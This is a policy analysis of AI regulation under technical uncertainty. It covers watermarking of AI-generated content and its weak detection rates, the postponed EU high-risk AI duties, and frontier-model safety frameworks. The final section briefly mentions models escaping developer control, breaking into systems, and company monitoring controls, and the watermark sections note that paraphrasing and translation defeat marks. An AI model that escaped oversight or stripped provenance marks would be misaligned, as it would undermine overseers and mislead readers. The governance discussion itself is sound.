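Training speech watermarks on neural codecs makes them more robust, but the benefit depends on which codecs the developers choose. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), training with either of two highly efficient codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising protection against several others. Yet watermarks trained on Mimi failed against SNAC, and vice versa. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that every method it tested remains vulnerable to changes in a recording's speed. A provider could honestly report excellent robustness and then lose it when a new codec becomes popular.

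The SynthID-Text figures come from Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They gave 500 open-ended questions to two open models, generated answers with and without the watermark, and set the detector to flag 1% of the unmarked answers. The detector missed most watermarked passages of 200 tokens, even though nobody had edited them. Google and Anthropic may do better with their own systems, because the test used a basic detector and the default watermark strength. Outsiders can't check, since neither company has published its settings.

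Delbianco and colleagues simulated word choices instead of using a real model, and allowed their detector to answer "inconclusive". At 200 tokens, about two-thirds of the marked texts got that answer. The 90% detection rate at 3,200 tokens is about the highest they could have found, because they set the detector's allowed miss rate at 10%. They tested only random replacements, so the results don't cover paraphrasing or translation.

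The two studies have different weaknesses, but both suggest that detectors often give an inconclusive result when a watermarked text is only a few paragraphs long. This matters because many of the texts people want to check, such as reviews and single messages, are short.

### What the Code accepts

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts and published in June, requires signatories to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, because no single technique meets all four criteria in most cases. If a screenshot removes the metadata, the watermark may survive.

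For free-form text above the 200-token threshold, the Code requires only a watermark, although watermarks often fail on short passages. Logging and fingerprinting could identify an exact copy, but they are optional and don't suffice by themselves. According to Mondaq, an earlier draft would have let providers rely on them where neither metadata nor watermarks worked reliably, for example in text. Privacy is a plausible reason for the change, since the Code warns about it and requires signatories to limit how long they keep logs.

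Signatories must also make their marks robust to a long list of ordinary changes, which for text include paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Earlier research reviewed by Nemecek and colleagues found that paraphrasing greatly weakens text watermarks and that translation removes them. The Code can require robustness to both only because it adds "to the extent technically feasible". A signatory probably has to test its watermark against translation but doesn't have to pass the test.

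The Code also does not set a minimum score. It calls for "low error rates" and a "high level of reliability", again as far as feasible. Whether a detector that finds 39% of passages is good enough depends on what other providers can achieve, and few of them publish this.

The Code sets a separate phase-in period for interoperability, giving signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detection service or a public signal showing which company's detector to use. The choice affects accuracy because each additional detector someone checks can raise a false alarm. If someone checks a human-written essay with 20 companies' detectors, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags it is about 18%. A signal that points to the right detector would avoid most of those checks.

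### What the Commission left out

The guidelines narrow the duty in several ways, and only some of them have much to do with feasibility:

| Output | Treatment | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, image captions and labels | Outside the duty | Too short, and little risk of deception |
| Source code, including comments that form part of it | Outside the duty | Written for computers to run |
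| Messages between machines that no person sees | Outside the duty | Nobody to deceive |
| Grammar correction, translation and other minor editing | Exempt | The meaning stays the same |
| Internal technical documents that only a limited group of professionals will see | No mark needed, if the company prevents wider sharing | Cost outweighs a small benefit |
| Instructions from a closed product, such as a car's navigation system | Metadata is enough, if the output can't leave the product | Low risk |
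| Live content in games or virtual reality that nobody records | No mark needed if marking is infeasible and users know it is AI-generated | Feasibility |

Nemecek and colleagues also tested the watermark on 364 programming problems. Correct answers fell by about three percentage points on one model and didn't measurably change on the other. The detector did barely better than chance, which they treat as a failure to meet the duty to make output detectable. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code from that duty, so the failure matters only for ordinary text that is equally predictable.

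Some providers will mark more content than they are required to. Anthropic watermarks translations because Claude chooses every word of the translation. It also planned to apply the watermark worldwide at first because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe.

The Code's 200-token threshold lets signatories leave a 100-word reply unmarked, although the guidelines exclude only very short output, such as captions. Signatories who do this are probably safe, because the Commission formally assessed the Code as adequate in July 2026. But following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so a court could still rule against them.

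### Who checks a provider's claim

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the duty. The AI Office enforces it where the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, which covers the best-known chatbots. Anyone can complain to these authorities, which can also investigate on their own initiative.

Providers that have signed the Code must test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards, across different lengths and types of content, and document how they comply. Authorities can request the documents and access to the marking and detection tools. Signatories can use internal benchmarks until recognised ones emerge, and can choose whether to involve independent experts.

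Providers that haven't signed the Code must show that their own approach is adequate. The European Commission recommends that they do a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information. This gives companies a good reason to sign, and about 190 organisations had done so by August 2026, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

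The quality of these records will depend on details that an authority could easily miss. Delbianco and colleagues demonstrate two mistakes that would make a watermark look much better than it is:

- A provider might assume that its detector can ignore the spoiled scores and use only those that survive editing. For a text of about 4,000 tokens, it would then claim that the watermark survives the replacement of 36% of tokens, when the true figure is 20%.
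- It might calibrate its detector on clean text and then use it on edited text. With 15% of tokens replaced, the share of marked texts that the detector wrongly reported as having no watermark rose from about 10% to at least 80%.

Under one proposal, providers would issue a certificate before launch stating the lengths and types of text and the amounts of editing for which the detector works, as well as the cases where it doesn't. An authority could test such specific claims, whereas "robust as far as feasible" gives it little to test.

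Nemecek and colleagues want providers to publish more evidence, including matched outputs with and without the watermark and how strongly they apply it. They argue that this wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove, because the attacks that work don't depend on those settings. They also want accredited auditors to examine how companies manage their keys. A company could trace text to its source by giving each customer a different key, and no outside test could reveal this. Anthropic denies that its watermark carries any identifying information, but users can't verify this.

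This criticism is strongest for the public and researchers. Authorities already have the right to request documents and access, so they could check many of these claims if they have enough skilled staff.

### When the grace period ended

Providers had four months to adapt systems already on the market. Anthropic, for instance, planned to watermark text from every model it launched on or after 2 August 2026 and to add the watermark to its older models over the following months.

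The grace period ended on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted that providers of older systems could now face fines. There seem to have been no reports of enforcement in the first few days, which is unsurprising because an authority would first have to test a system, request the provider's records and hear its explanation. It is also too early to know how many older systems carry marks.

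Providers don't have to mark content that their systems generated before August 2026, so a missing mark will be weak evidence of human authorship for a long time.

### Whether "state of the art" rewards research

A benchmark that rises with technology should encourage firms to improve the technology, but it could also let them decide how fast the benchmark rises. The Commission's guidelines tie the state of the art to accepted "good practice", which doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental. DeltaMark, for example, detected far more recordings than AudioSeal after DAC compression, but it comes from a September 2026 research paper and probably isn't good practice yet. It may become good practice only when large providers adopt it, and they could be slow to do so if adoption raises what regulators expect of them.

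Text providers have particularly weak incentives to improve their watermarks and detectors. They can keep restricting their detectors to experts until better detectors become the state of the art. A stronger watermark mostly benefits readers, while the provider may lose customers. Car makers had a similar problem with cleaner exhaust, which mostly benefited the public. After Anthropic announced its watermark, the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and a tool that claimed to remove the mark received over 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week.

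The Code does little to offset this. It encourages signatories to invest in research but doesn't require it. LexisNexis (2026) describes a general softening in the second draft, with some proposed commitments becoming optional. Providers can also replace the two required layers with a single technique if they prove it is at least as good. This gives them more reason to find a cheaper way to meet today's standard than to improve on it.

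Industry also had some say in where the limits fall. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), drafting co-chair Kalina Bontcheva said the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. She defended it by saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. This is a reasonable answer to users who feared worse writing, and Nemecek and colleagues found no measurable harm to prose quality. But a threshold chosen to protect quality doesn't ensure that a detector works on texts just over that length.

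*Transparency as Architecture* (2026), which appeared before the final Code, argues that a provider can't tell from the Act whether a particular watermark is effective enough or how to measure its robustness. The Code has since specified which methods to use, but not how well they must perform. This uncertainty could discourage research, because a company that improves its detector from 40% to 60% doesn't know whether it has reduced its legal risk.

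Another argument for the benchmark, besides its ability to tighten without a new law, is that the duty appears to have helped move text watermarks from the laboratory into products. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI had built one by 2024 but chose not to release it, partly because it feared false accusations and unfair effects on non-native speakers. Google had published its method and was using it in Gemini. The technology existed, but many companies lacked a reason to use it, and a rule that demands only current good practice can give them one.

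Outsiders can also raise the benchmark for technical feasibility, as independent inventors did for California's exhaust controls in 1964. Specialist firms that sell marking tools can sign the Code, and they benefit if regulators expect more. They have the best chance of doing this with images and audio, because they can add a watermark after the AI system has generated the content. SynthID-Text works during text generation, so an outside firm needs the provider's cooperation. Researchers can at least experiment on open models, as Nemecek and colleagues did.

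Common tests would probably do the most to stop providers from deciding for themselves what is technically feasible. *WARP* (2026) compares 32 image watermarks under 34 attack settings, using the same false-alarm rate for each. If the AI Office endorsed a benchmark like this and published providers' results, a provider with weak results would find it harder to claim that nobody could do better. Text watermarks also have benchmarks, but these use different text lengths, attacks and false-alarm rates, so their results are hard to compare. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found no empirical evidence on interoperability.

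### California and China

Two other large jurisdictions avoid part of the problem by requiring less. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative systems with over a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. California postponed the law from January to 2 August 2026, so its rules took effect in the same week as the EU's, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted. China's labelling measures, which have applied since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata.

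| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Hidden mark | Metadata and a watermark for most files under the Code, a watermark alone for free-form text | A hidden disclosure that the provider's tool can detect | Metadata, with watermarks encouraged |
| Where feasibility comes in | It limits how effective, interoperable, robust and reliable the solution must be | It limits what information the disclosure contains and how hard it must be to remove | No general qualifier on the metadata duty |
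| Starting date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

California's law has a feasibility qualifier much like the EU's, but it doesn't cover text, where the qualifier would matter most. Lawmakers there therefore don't have to decide how good a text watermark should be, and the law gives companies no reason to develop one.

China requires providers to put a hidden label in the metadata of AI-generated files, but only recommends watermarking, which companies can't yet do well. Any competent provider can add metadata, so the requirement needs no general exemption for technical infeasibility, and an inspector can check compliance in seconds. This makes the rule easier to enforce than the EU's, but a provider can comply fully with a label that disappears when someone takes a screenshot.

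## Postponing AI duties until technical standards exist

Providers of high-risk AI systems mostly argued that they couldn't comply because nobody had told them what would count as compliance, not because the technology was missing. The EU largely accepted this argument when it postponed the duties in July 2026.

### What the standards do

The AI Act describes its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms. For example, a hiring tool needs an "appropriate level of accuracy", and its training data must be "sufficiently representative". A company selling such a tool could reasonably ask how accurate it must be, for which groups of applicants, and on which test.

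Harmonised standards are meant to answer these questions. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and providers can choose whether to follow them. In its request for the AI standards, the Commission explains that authorities must presume that a system built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider that uses its own methods has to show that they are good enough.

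Providers can therefore comply without standards, but doing so is more expensive and less certain, especially for small ones that can't afford much legal advice. The lack of standards matters more for biometric systems, such as face recognition, because their providers can assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise, an outside body must do it. Providers of hiring and credit tools assess themselves with or without standards, so a shortage of approved assessors doesn't hold them up.

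### Why they were late

CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the AI standards, which their joint committee of experts, JTC 21, drafts largely by consensus. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission gave them until August, which they also missed.

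The committee writing standards for the AI Act worked for about a year from a text that could still change, because legislators didn't finish the Act until 2024. The subject was also harder than most, since engineers have long experience with standards for electrical insulation but much less with standards for fairness in hiring.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. The bodies also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS, which describes the main tension as one between speed and consensus, reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious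 unintended consequences. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that November, Commission officials stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The members' concern is reasonable. A harmonised standard protects the companies that follow it, so a company gains from one that is easy to meet, and wide consultation makes it harder for a few companies to get such a standard. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, followed questions about the transparency of the standards bodies and the mix of experts on the committee. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published on 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

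The Commission was late as well. It should have published guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox reported that these were still in draft that June. The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", an official substitute for harmonised standards, if the standards bodies miss their deadline. The Commission could have started writing them in 2025, but none were ready when the EU postponed the duties.

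### The Commission's movable start date

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed starting the duties after it issued a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" existed (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The duties would have begun six months after the decision for stand-alone systems and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. Without a decision, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

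The supporting measures could be harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines, and the proposal didn't define "adequate". So the Commission could have started the phase-in period without any standards, by publishing guidelines and declaring them adequate, or it could have waited for a complete set of standards. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that this left businesses with a "moving target".

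The standards bodies could have delayed the start of the duties by working slowly, though only until the final dates. If the committee finished in time for a Commission decision at the end of March 2027, providers of hiring tools would have to comply by the end of September. If the committee took three months longer, those providers would have until 2 December, about two months more. Providers of AI in regulated products would gain the full three months.

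These gains are small, and there is no sign anyone planned to exploit them. But many of the people who write technical standards work for companies that will have to follow them, and the proposal would have rewarded those companies for delay. Outside inventors could overcome a similar weakness in California's exhaust rules of the 1960s by building the devices themselves, but an outsider can't finish a European standard alone.

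### Why legislators fixed the dates

Both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred fixed dates. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later, according to a briefing by the European Parliament (2026). The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the Commission's two final dates and removed the decision that could have brought them forward. (This is the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI.)

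| | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duties | A Commission decision, then 6 or 12 months | The calendar |
| Latest start for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Latest start for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Who can start them earlier | The Commission | Only the legislature |
| Who can hold them up | The Commission or the standards bodies, until the latest date | Only the legislature |
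| What late standards do for firms | May give them more time | Leave them less time to prepare |

The law's preamble refers to legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays. A company designing a product for 2028 can plan around a known date much more easily than around a decision that might come at any time. Fixed dates also leave a politically important choice to elected legislators.

Under the proposal, the duties could have started earlier than they will now, but never later, so the public gave something up in exchange. The loss is probably small for stand-alone systems, because a Commission decision would have mattered only if it came before 2 June 2027, and most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

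Fixed dates give companies a better reason to help finish the standards, because late standards leave them less time to apply them and no automatic extension. But the original AI Act also had a fixed date, and legislators moved it when the standards were late. Committee members could reasonably expect another postponement if the standards aren't ready in 2027.

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months after it was proposed and six days before the duties it postponed were due to begin. At the same pace, the Commission would need to propose any further delay for stand-alone systems by about the end of March 2027. If it has not done so by then, the duties will be considerably more likely to start in December as scheduled.

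The Commission did not compare the alternatives in a formal impact assessment, arguing that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Yet legislators soon replaced its movable start date with fixed dates, which affect standards bodies and companies' planning differently. The Commission could also have compared a shorter delay, or one that covered fewer duties.

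### A hiring tool sold before or after the date

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, so the start date matters most to a company with a product nearly ready. The exemption covers both the company that provides the system and the organisations that use it.

Suppose two companies develop similar tools that rank job applicants. One tool goes on sale on 2 November 2027, a month before the duties begin, and the other on 2 January 2028, a month after. Suppose also that compliance costs €300,000 upfront plus €60,000 a year, and that each company expects to sell its tool for five years. After three years, each could switch to a better model that would bring in an extra €400,000.

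| | First sold on 2 November 2027 | First sold on 2 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties at launch | None | All |
| Compliance cost over five years without the upgrade | Nothing | €600,000 |
| Copies sold to new customers in 2030 | Exempt, if they are the same type and model | Must comply |
| Extra compliance cost of the upgrade | €420,000 | €50,000 for a new assessment |
| Does the upgrade pay? | No | Yes |

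The company that launched in November saves €600,000 by leaving the tool alone. The upgrade counts here as a significant change, so the company would have to pay the initial €300,000 and two years of running costs if it made the upgrade. The November company would lose €20,000 by upgrading, while the company that launched in January would gain €350,000 from the same improvement. Job applicants could be left with the worse tool because its maker avoided the safety duties.

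The exemption also gives companies a reason to release early. A company that planned to launch in January could sell a single copy to a friendly customer in November and start its main sales campaign in the spring. One lawful sale is enough under the preamble, though a court might not accept a sham sale. Rushing is also risky because an unfinished tool will probably need changes, and a big enough change ends the exemption.

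It is unclear how big a change must be to end an exemption. The original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is broadly either a change of purpose or a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first compliance assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. But an exempt tool never had a compliance assessment, so it is hard to tell which changes its provider had planned for. The Commission has promised guidelines on this. A strict reading could end many exemptions quickly, because AI companies retire old models and the tools built on them must move to new ones.

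A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design never changes. Systems for private employers have no such deadline. A deadline for all systems would have limited the benefit of launching early. If that deadline were August 2030, for instance, a company that launched a system in November 2027 would have to pay for compliance after less than three years, and would have much less reason to avoid upgrading the system.

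Under UN Regulation 155, old car models keep their easier cybersecurity requirements when they are updated, unless the changes create a new type. An equivalent rule for AI might let a provider keep its exemption after making changes that reduce bias or errors, although the provider would need some way to prove that the changes had that effect.

There are good reasons to exempt existing products. Without an exemption, a company that had lawfully sold a tool for years might have to withdraw it, and its customers would have to find another at short notice. Applicants still have legal protection under the exemption, because EU laws on discrimination and data protection cover both tools. Some employers may also insist on a compliant product, which would reduce the advantage of the November launch.

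### The case for waiting

Companies had a fairly strong argument that preparing before the standards existed could waste work. A provider that built its own testing system for August 2026 could have found a year later that the official standard required different tests. Large companies can absorb that loss more easily than start-ups. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with the coming standards. The interviews are useful evidence about the practical difficulties, but every interviewee came from an organisation with an interest in the outcome.

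In June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to judge loan applications, also welcomed the postponement. From August, they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. That duty needs no elaborate standard, so there was little reason to delay it.

The missing national authorities were a further problem. Companies would have had nobody to ask about an unclear requirement, and countries might later have interpreted it differently. The Commission estimated that its whole package of amendments could save between €297 million and €433 million. That estimate covers many changes besides the new dates, so we can't tell from it how much the postponement alone would save.

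The extra time may not solve the problem. The final law gives the Commission until 1 August 2027 to explain how the AI Act fits with other product safety laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after they are sold. A provider of a hiring tool could therefore receive the monitoring guidance only three months before it has to comply.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are "more cosmetic than real" because the EU only bought more time. If she is right, good standards will help companies understand the burden but won't remove it, and companies will probably ask for another delay or for lighter duties in 2027.

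### The case against waiting

The postponement gives companies at least 16 more months to launch new systems for assessing job and loan applicants without meeting the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 111, many of those systems will remain exempt long after December 2027. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights because the requirements and the systems they cover would stay the same. The text does keep both the same, but applicants won't have the protection of those requirements until they take effect.

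The Commission published an estimate of what companies would save but no estimate of the harm from excusing firms that could have complied, so it is impossible to tell whether the postponement was worthwhile. Estimating that harm would have been difficult, since nobody knows how many applicants AI screening tools wrongly reject. But even a rough range would have shown how bad the tools would need to be for the harm from the delay to exceed the savings.

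The postponement also covered duties that hardly depend on technical standards. For example, employers will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, which doesn't require an agreed measure of accuracy, and providers will have to keep records of how a system works. The EU's data protection authorities made a similar point in January 2026, when they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

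Legislators could have required notices and basic records from August 2026 and delayed the technical requirements until the standards were ready. This would have worked like the interim limits on 1975 cars. Companies could object to splitting the duties because a record of a system's accuracy means little without an agreed way to measure it. That objection applies to some of the records but not to the notices.

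The debate has shifted to enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

### The standards in late 2026

Only one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, had been completed and officially recognised by October 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. That was more than three years after the Commission's original request.

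EN 18286 probably settles the easier questions. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, a company's procedures for developing and checking its products. The standard applies to every sector. It can help the provider of a hiring tool decide who should approve a new version and what records to keep, but the provider still needs other standards to know how to test for accuracy or bias.

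In October the remaining standards were still in development, and the standards bodies aimed to finish them by the end of the year. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission then reviews each standard against the Act before giving it legal effect. The Commission recognised EN 18286 about three months after it was adopted. If the others are adopted by the end of December 2026 and recognition takes as long, providers of stand-alone systems will have about eight months to apply them, or about two if adoption slips to the end of June 2027.

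### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on AI systems that help decide who gets jobs, loans, housing and other important services. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators couldn't agree on how to amend it, and in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on notices and explanations to the people affected. The new law's start date is 1 January 2027.

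Many of the duties in the original Colorado law never took effect, so a company that built a full risk management programme for February 2026 spent some of that money unnecessarily, and one that ignored the law was better off. Experiences like this probably make companies elsewhere less willing to prepare early, including in the EU, where so far only the dates of most high-risk duties have changed.

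South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Companies still have to comply during that time, and officials can use it to answer questions and improve their guidance. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), so large companies may care more about their reputation than about the grace period.

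| | EU | Colorado | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems | 1 February 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| What changed | Start moved by 16 months | Start moved by five months, then a new law | No fines for at least a year |
| Duties | Largely the same | Narrower | The same |
| Position in early December 2026 | Start due on 2 December 2027 | New law due to start on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines on hold |

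If the EU had followed Korea's approach, keeping August 2026 as the start date and delaying only the fines, Article 111 would have exempted only systems sold before that date. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply, so its maker would have gained nothing by rushing it to market. But without fines or standards, careful companies might have spent money on compliance while their competitors waited.

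## Safety duties for the most capable AI models

Postponing the rules for hiring tools prolongs serious but familiar harms, whereas a very capable model might help someone build a biological weapon, break into other companies' computers or escape its developer's control. If the developer has tried and failed to prevent this, the rules must specify what happens to the model.

### Two defaults

When a developer can't yet meet a safety duty in full, regulators can either relax the duty to what the developer can achieve and allow the model's release, or forbid release until the developer complies. The 1975 car standards formally took the second approach, because a car that failed certification couldn't be sold, but the one-year suspension relaxed the duty instead. Medicines regulators mostly forbid a company from selling a drug until it shows the drug is safe enough, even if nobody knows how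 to make the drug safer.

A feasibility exemption usually assumes that people can tolerate the product without the missing technology, as the D.C. Circuit assumed they could tolerate another year of polluting cars. But if nobody can build a safeguard for a dangerous model, that can be a reason to withhold the model rather than exempt it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model six months early would bring society €20 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost €2 trillion. Society is better off waiting if early release raises the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A developer that would earn €5 billion from early release, and could lose at most its own value of €100 billion, is better off waiting only if the increase is more than five points. Between one and five points, the developer gains by releasing early even though the public would be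 better off waiting. It therefore matters a great deal who judges the risk, especially as there is no agreed way to measure it.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations to have. Providers must evaluate these models in line with the state of the art, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't excuse a provider that can't reduce a risk, but it doesn't expressly forbid that provider from releasing the model.

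A voluntary Code of Practice for these models, separate from the one on marking content, fills the gap. Under the no-release default in its Safety and Security chapter, a provider sets criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead only if the model meets them.

The chapter's definitions also set a high standard. It uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, which is ahead of ordinary best practice, whereas the guidelines on marking content count only accepted good practice. A measure is "appropriate" only if it suits its purpose, even if that requires methods beyond the state of the art. So a provider that signs this Code can't defend a weak safeguard merely by pointing out that its rivals have nothing better.

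But the provider still decides what risk is acceptable. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with both the Code and Californian law. Under the framework, if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented", but the framework does not put a figure on acceptable risk. It sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework does not list the safeguards that each tier requires.

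Some wording in OpenAI's framework works as a feasibility qualifier, such as the statement that OpenAI estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The tiers for loss of control, except those for AI that improves itself, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially", so the condition for release is vaguest for one of the gravest risks. If OpenAI finds that it isn't following the Code, it will draft and carry out a remediation plan, but the framework sets no deadline for the plan.

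The framework is cautious about what a model can do. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The same burden of proof doesn't apply to safeguards, whose adequacy the company calls a matter of review and "appropriate safety margins".

The provider judges first, but a regulator can overrule it later. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

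The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk duties didn't change this phase-in period. The Commission's guidelines also spare providers from retraining those models where they can't undo past actions, or where information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover. Providers have to disclose and justify such gaps. This relief mainly concerns copyright and records of training data, so it doesn't obviously excuse a missing safeguard. It will probably matter less each year because developers often replace their leading models.

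### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

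SB 53 lets each company decide whether to promise to hold back unsafe models or only to do its best, and requires it to keep whichever promise it makes. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

This approach exists because nobody in government yet knows enough to write the requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design the safeguards, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. The resulting evidence can then inform stricter laws. This seems a sensible way to learn, but it delays any decision about a missing safeguard, and the law sets no date for that decision.

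New York's RAISE Act came close to the other approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have decided what was unreasonable, whatever the company's own policy allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law and remove the bar on release. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, leaves the first judgement about safeguards to the developer, as California's does.

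### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, whose parent company SpaceX appears in later lists. The two-page document sets out four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

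- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an external auditor that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These layers do not stop a company from releasing a model while a problem remains. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it acknowledges that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

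The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

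The order of these dates is slightly odd, since each company will hire an auditor a month before it has to have the standards. An early auditor could help improve the standards, but it could also end up checking a company against whatever the company has decided it can manage. The administration may let the industry go further and set up its own body to write safety standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Common standards would make it harder for one company to set itself an easy test, although the companies would still decide together what was achievable.

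| Rule | If an adequate safeguard is missing | Who judges first | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | A signatory holds the model back until the risk is acceptable | The provider, by its own criteria | The AI Office and the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The company does what its published framework promises | The company | The attorney general, if the company breaks its framework |
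| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | The company | The attorney general |
| White House accord | The company should fix the problem, but may release the model | The company | An auditor it hires and a committee of its board, without legal powers |

### Company policies as deferral clauses

Because these rules rely heavily on companies' own frameworks, the most important exemptions may be those companies write for themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. A voluntary promise can therefore gain legal force, along with any escape clause in it.

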